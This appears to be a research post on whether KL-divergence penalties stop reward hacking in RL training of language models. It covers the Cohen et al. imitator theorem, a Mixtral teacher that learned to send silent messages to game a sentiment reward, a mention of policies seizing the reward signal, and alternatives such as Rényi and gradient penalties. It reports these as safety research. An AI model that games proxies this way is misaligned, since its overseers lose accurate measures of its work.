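The best policy for the proxy in a 2-nat ball is much better than the base policy, but the best one in a 10-nat ball is worse. For best-of-n, under the formula of Yano and colleagues, the highest wrong score should match the highest correct score at about 3,000 answers. The sizes in this example are invented, and real scores have an upper limit, so the turning point for an actual reward model could lie well outside the ball. But the example doesn't depend on heavy tails or an unusual route through policy space.

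### A base policy that cannot rule things out

A KL limit is meant to keep a model close to behaviour that people trust. But the base policy only imitates the people who wrote its training data. Because it is uncertain about what they would do, it may give some probability to things they would never do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable optimiser can exploit this uncertainty.

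Training an imitator keeps the divergence of the trusted policy from the imitator small. This doesn't guarantee that the divergence of the optimised policy from the trusted one is small, which is what safety requires. Suppose the trusted policy is that of a person who never presses a certain button, and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The person's policy diverges from the imitator's by only 0.01 nats. An optimised policy that also presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator's policy but infinite divergence from the person's.

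Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first time a certain kind of message arrives. Once E occurs, there is a policy whose expected proxy reward exceeds any chosen value v below the maximum and whose KL divergence from the imitator is at most a constant times

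Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(x)).

K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, U is the proxy, ξ(x) is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The divergence covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, and the bound does not depend on how long that is.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues pair each program the imitator considers with a modified one. The modified program makes the same predictions until E happens, then switches to a policy with nearly maximal proxy reward. The switch takes at most Δ extra bits, so the modified program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Data from before E cannot separate the two, so after E the imitator still gives the switch a weight of at least 2^−Δ.

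If an imitator gives a policy weight w, it assigns every sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the policy assigns it. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at most ln(1/w). If w is one in 22,000, the bound is about 10 nats, whether the policy runs for a minute or a year.

More training data helps very little, because although it makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The danger also depends on the agent being able to find a nearly optimal policy, and on such a policy being harmful, for instance because it takes control of the reward signal. The ideal imitator is uncomputable, so no real system can run it. Cohen and colleagues treat it as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction, and they acknowledge that their experiment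 does not directly validate the theorem.

In that experiment, a model played a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral-8x7B was the base policy and also wrote the student's replies. The reward was how positive the sentiment of each reply was, from 0 to 1. The network's design enforced a total KL limit of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which each scored a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because further empty messages are easy to predict once a conversation has gone silent. With 10 nats, the teacher used the same strategy less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base policy's transcripts better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and better than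 the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the human conversations that Mixtral imitates. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total KL limit, so a low average divergence per token did not prevent it.

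### A more cautious imitator

The proposed remedy is to measure KL divergence from a pessimistic imitator. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. Any probability left over goes to asking a human for help.

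If the correct model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, so it never takes an action the person would never take. If the imitator considered the correct model at the start, a suitable plausibility threshold keeps that model in the set with high probability.

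This repairs the base policy, but a policy within the KL limit can still produce rare outputs often. If the person does something harmful once in a million times, a 10-nat limit allows the policy to do it up to 76% of the time. The remedy is also only theoretical so far, since nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. An ensemble of models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

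### Whether training finds these policies

Defenders of KL limits can reply that most of these results show only that certain policies exist in the ball, and training may never find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* concedes that the policies in its theorem, which have high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, are one family among many that score well, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A bounded reward also rules out the extreme case, in which proxy reward grows without limit while KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

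Sampling limits partly support the first part of this reply. A training run with 10,000 prompts and 32 answers to each samples 320,000 answers. If a hack has a probability of one in a million per answer and training does not raise it indirectly, the chance that the hack appears at all is about 27%. The optimiser cannot directly reinforce a hack that never appears. But a hack with a base probability of one in a thousand would appear about 320 times, and a 10-nat ball allows a policy that uses it in every answer.

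Bounding the reward offers limited protection against hacking, since all rewards were between 0 and 1 in the example where true reward fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Clipping a reward can also introduce new errors. For instance, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would get the same reward for any loss beyond the clipping threshold, however large.

Experiments with KL penalties have had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues found that a penalty stopped a model from exploiting one loophole in a faulty grader, but also prevented most of the learning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge model that gave scores without reasoning first. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking with no penalty and at all four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1. Along with the silent teacher, this is evidence that ordinary training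 can find hacks despite a KL penalty or limit, at least when the hacks are not extremely rare.

### Alternatives to the KL penalty

One response is to use a divergence that penalises rare behaviour more heavily than KL does, such as Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. It becomes KL divergence as the order approaches 1, and equals ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. Under a 10-nat limit, the one-in-a-million behaviour can reach a probability of 76% with KL, but only 15% at order 2 and 6% at order 4. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit caps the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

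They also trained a model on proxy scores raised to powers of up to 10 to make the tails heavier. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. The same contrast appeared with unmodified scores when they trained a model to find token sequences that fool a reward model. But all the penalties had the same weight, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall.

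Another response is to steer training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the proxy reward, without restricting distance from the base policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from February 2026, does this by subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared length of the proxy's gradient. The idea is that many hacks are sharp peaks in the proxy, such as odd formatting that confuses a judge.

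The paper compares this method with KL penalties on Qwen 2.5 models. The win rates in the table are against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1-Nano. The accuracies are on school-level word problems, after training with a small language model as the judge.

| | Win rate, 0.5B (%) | Win rate, 1.5B (%) | Win rate, 3B (%) | Accuracy, 0.5B (%) | Accuracy, 1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
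| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty helped in every column. With the judge, the 1.5B model fell to 1.9% without the penalty but gained 18 points over the starting model with it. The gradient penalty did better still. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, the KL penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while the gradient penalty raised it to 56.2%.

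Another experiment supports the defenders' view that how training proceeds matters. In theory, periodically replacing the base policy with the current one only weakens the KL penalty. But a 1-billion-parameter model trained with such resets beat reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for one trained with a fixed penalty, and no fixed penalty weight did as well as the resets.

A gradient penalty excludes no policies, so every hacking pair remains available to the optimiser. The paper's theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model outputs discrete tokens. It covers only hacks at sharp peaks. If the proxy gives high scores to a broad, flat region of bad answers, the gradient penalty could steer training towards that region.
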